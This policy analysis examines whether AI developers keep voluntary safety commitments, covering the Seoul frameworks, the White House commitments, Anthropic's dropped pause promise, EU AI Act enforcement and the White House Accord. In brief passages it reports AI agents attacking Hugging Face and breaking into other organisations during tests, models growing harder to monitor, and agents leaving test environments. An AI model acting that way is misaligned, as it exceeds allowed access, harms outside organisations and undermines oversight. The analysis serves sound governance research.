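Developers have mostly written the documents they promised, but many of those documents let them decide later what to do. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. Much less is known about whether they test their models better as a result, and nobody has shown that the commitments have prevented any harm.

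### Why a company would follow a standard

The most direct reason for developers to follow a standard or code is the law. A law can refer to the standard or code, and a regulator can then check whether companies comply. The EU has had both the law and the regulator in place for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models.

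California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a commitment to "consider" testing is much harder to break than a commitment to run a particular test before every release.

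Buyers can also demand a test without waiting for a new law. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller had tested it according to ISO/IEC 42119-8. Certification makes such demands easier to check, because an outside auditor confirms that a company meets a standard. Companies can already get certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, but these cover how a company organises its work, not whether its model can write a cyberattack.

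An insurer could charge less to developers that let METR test their models. But insurers usually set prices using past losses, and the worst AI risks have little loss history. Insurance and procurement probably suit finished products better than frontier research. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could have asked for a certificate.

Concern for reputation can influence companies without a regulator, but only if there is public information about them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. This is one reason researchers score companies on their promises.

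Law and reputation are the main pressures on frontier developers today, and neither yet pushes them toward a single evaluation standard. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise only to "take into account" international standards and emerging best practice. A company could read the Network's guide, decide not to follow its advice and still keep that promise.

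### What the Seoul signatories published

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases, as IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

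Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to send a framework to the AI Office. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public can't read.

METR also checked what the 12 frameworks contain:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft | 11 |
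| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 |

Elicitation is the least common of these, although a test without it can easily miss a dangerous ability. A company may do elicitation without promising to. METR's count records only whether an element is present, so a vague condition for halting development counts as much as a precise one.

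Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the AI safety group SaferAI, tried to measure how much the same 12 frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

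That combined score was 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to evaluation standards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can copy governance from other industries, but methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still need to be developed. If so, pressure alone won't produce good tests, and the work of the Network and SC 42 matters more.

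Most companies weakened their rules with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its safeguards, others could follow without breaking their own rules.

These scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, drawing on nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their rules. One of the study's authors also led the work that proposed the criteria. The study scores documents rather than behaviour, so a careless company with a long framework could outscore a careful one with a short framework.

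### The White House and Hiroshima commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done to meet their commitments. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, including red teaming, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Apple joined in 2024.

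The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red teams. They gave a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitments.

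The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower one fits the individual scores. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored 0 out of 3 points and three scored 2. If the other two scored 1 each, the total is 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because most of them didn't require it to publish anything. A company might even withhold details about its security to keep its systems secure. High scores can also mislead, since some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either.

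The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. For example, a company that already hired outside red teams could sign and receive credit for doing so without changing anything.

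The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct in 2023 with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI, including risk management and transparency reporting. Companies signed the White House commitments, whereas for this code they can answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported. If a company reports that it tests its models before release, an outsider would still need the test records to judge the quality of those tests.

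### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

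Anthropic was among the companies most likely to keep a burdensome promise under competitive pressure. It had written its policy before governments asked for one, and an earlier version got the highest score in SaferAI's study.

One of Anthropic's reasons is that a single company can't make the world safe by stopping. Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here’s How to Protect Your Organization* quotes the policy's warning that "developers with the weakest protections" could then set the pace. The more careful company would also lose some of its ability to do safety research.

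The other reason concerns evaluation. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It therefore wants developers to make a strong case that their models are safe, but admits that companies may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. An agreed evaluation standard could narrow those differences.

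*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic had loosened a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had not publicly defined the fourth, and it pointed to an October 2024 revision of the policy.

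Critics reply that readers had good reason to take the promise as firm. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause and presented that commitment as unconditional. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard limits and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than quietly break it.

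Anthropic's first argument is reasonable, but every other developer can make it too. If they all do, nobody pauses, however dangerous the models become. Companies could instead promise to pause if their main competitors did the same, but each would need a way to check the others. Without common tests and outside evaluators, a company could claim that its model was below the threshold and carry on.

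The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds. The company might argue that its new case-by-case judgements satisfy that promise, and no one has the authority to decide whether they do.

Some of the norm survived. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and kept a public policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions, up to 3.4. A company that no longer felt any duty to manage these risks would have had little reason to explain itself. But the promise that could have burdened it the most lasted less than three years. We can't infer from one case how other companies would behave, though most of them had promised less.

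### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding under the AI Act. A company that breaches the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to correct problems.

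The Code also requires more precision than many of the Seoul frameworks offer. According to METR's comparison, signatories must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he represents AI providers and describes the requests' title. Some questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and to say how they comply with EU copyright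 rules.

By November, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

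These requests show that the Commission is using its powers, but not whether the companies comply. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or published a finding on whether any had followed the Code. The companies' answers are not public.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is a sensible priority because, if a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, the AI Office needs to know whether the model lacked the ability or the testers did too little to elicit it.

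The Code also still needs interpretation. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the final text appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should divide four kinds of responsibility for risk among their staff. A company can hardly be blamed for misreading a rule that needed a separate report to explain it, but it could also use the uncertainty as an excuse for not complying.

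Fines would have political consequences. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

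Companies may not be able to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission would normally have five years to impose one, but *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help with difficult cases, although a fine imposed after ten years would not affect the model that led to it.

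### The White House Accord

The American approach relies on companies to check themselves and hire others to check them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control:

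1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's promise of an outside check is not qualified by "where appropriate", as the Paris Declaration's is. It also covers Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. But according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends to run one easy hacking test before each release, an auditor could confirm that it does so without assessing whether the test is any good.

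Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will, however, meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An audit would mean much more if they agreed on strict standards, but they could also choose ones that all six already meet.

| | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
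| What outsiders check | The riskiest models, with some exceptions | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who chooses the test | The company, within the Code's principles | The company, until the signatories agree on standards |
| Who can punish a failure | The Commission, under the AI Act | Nobody, under the Accord itself |
| Public evidence of compliance | Requests for information, but no published findings | No audit results known by the end of November 2026 |

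Two months is too short to judge the Accord by its results. The first useful evidence would be a published audit that names the auditor, describes the tests and lists the problems it found. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

### Does following a standard make AI safer?

The best evidence concerns the documents developers write. Researchers can count safety frameworks, compare their wording and see when a company changes them. These checks are useful because a regulator can't hold a company to a plan it hasn't written, but a company with a good plan may still run poor tests.

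There is some evidence that better methods produce better measurements. The Network's members almost closed the gap between Singapore's and the United States' maths scores by comparing their records and correcting their software. This shows that shared methods can help government institutes that want to use them, but no published study compares the quality of developers' own tests before and after they signed a commitment. Such a study would need access to old and new test records, and outsiders who could repeat some of the tests.

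There is no good evidence on whether the commitments have made accidents and attacks less frequent or less serious. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores for keeping promises in the White House study, and both had also signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code. In 2026, models from both companies broke into other organisations during tests. These incidents show that a high score doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't prove that the commitments failed. The two companies build some of the most capable models, test them heavily, and disclosed what happened. A less open company might have had similar incidents that nobody heard about.

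Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better, partly because both are so new. Counting incidents won't answer the question soon, because a new duty to report them would raise the count even if AI became safer. Comparing Europe with the United States wouldn't help much either, because companies often offer the same models in both places.

The worst outcomes are the hardest to study because they are rare. Suppose a standard cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That would be a great success, but the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the standard had worked.

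Researchers could learn more from smaller failures, such as agents leaving their test environment or users getting around safeguards. These happen often enough that researchers could count them if companies defined them in the same way and reported them whether or not anyone was harmed. The Paris signatories have so far only recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents.
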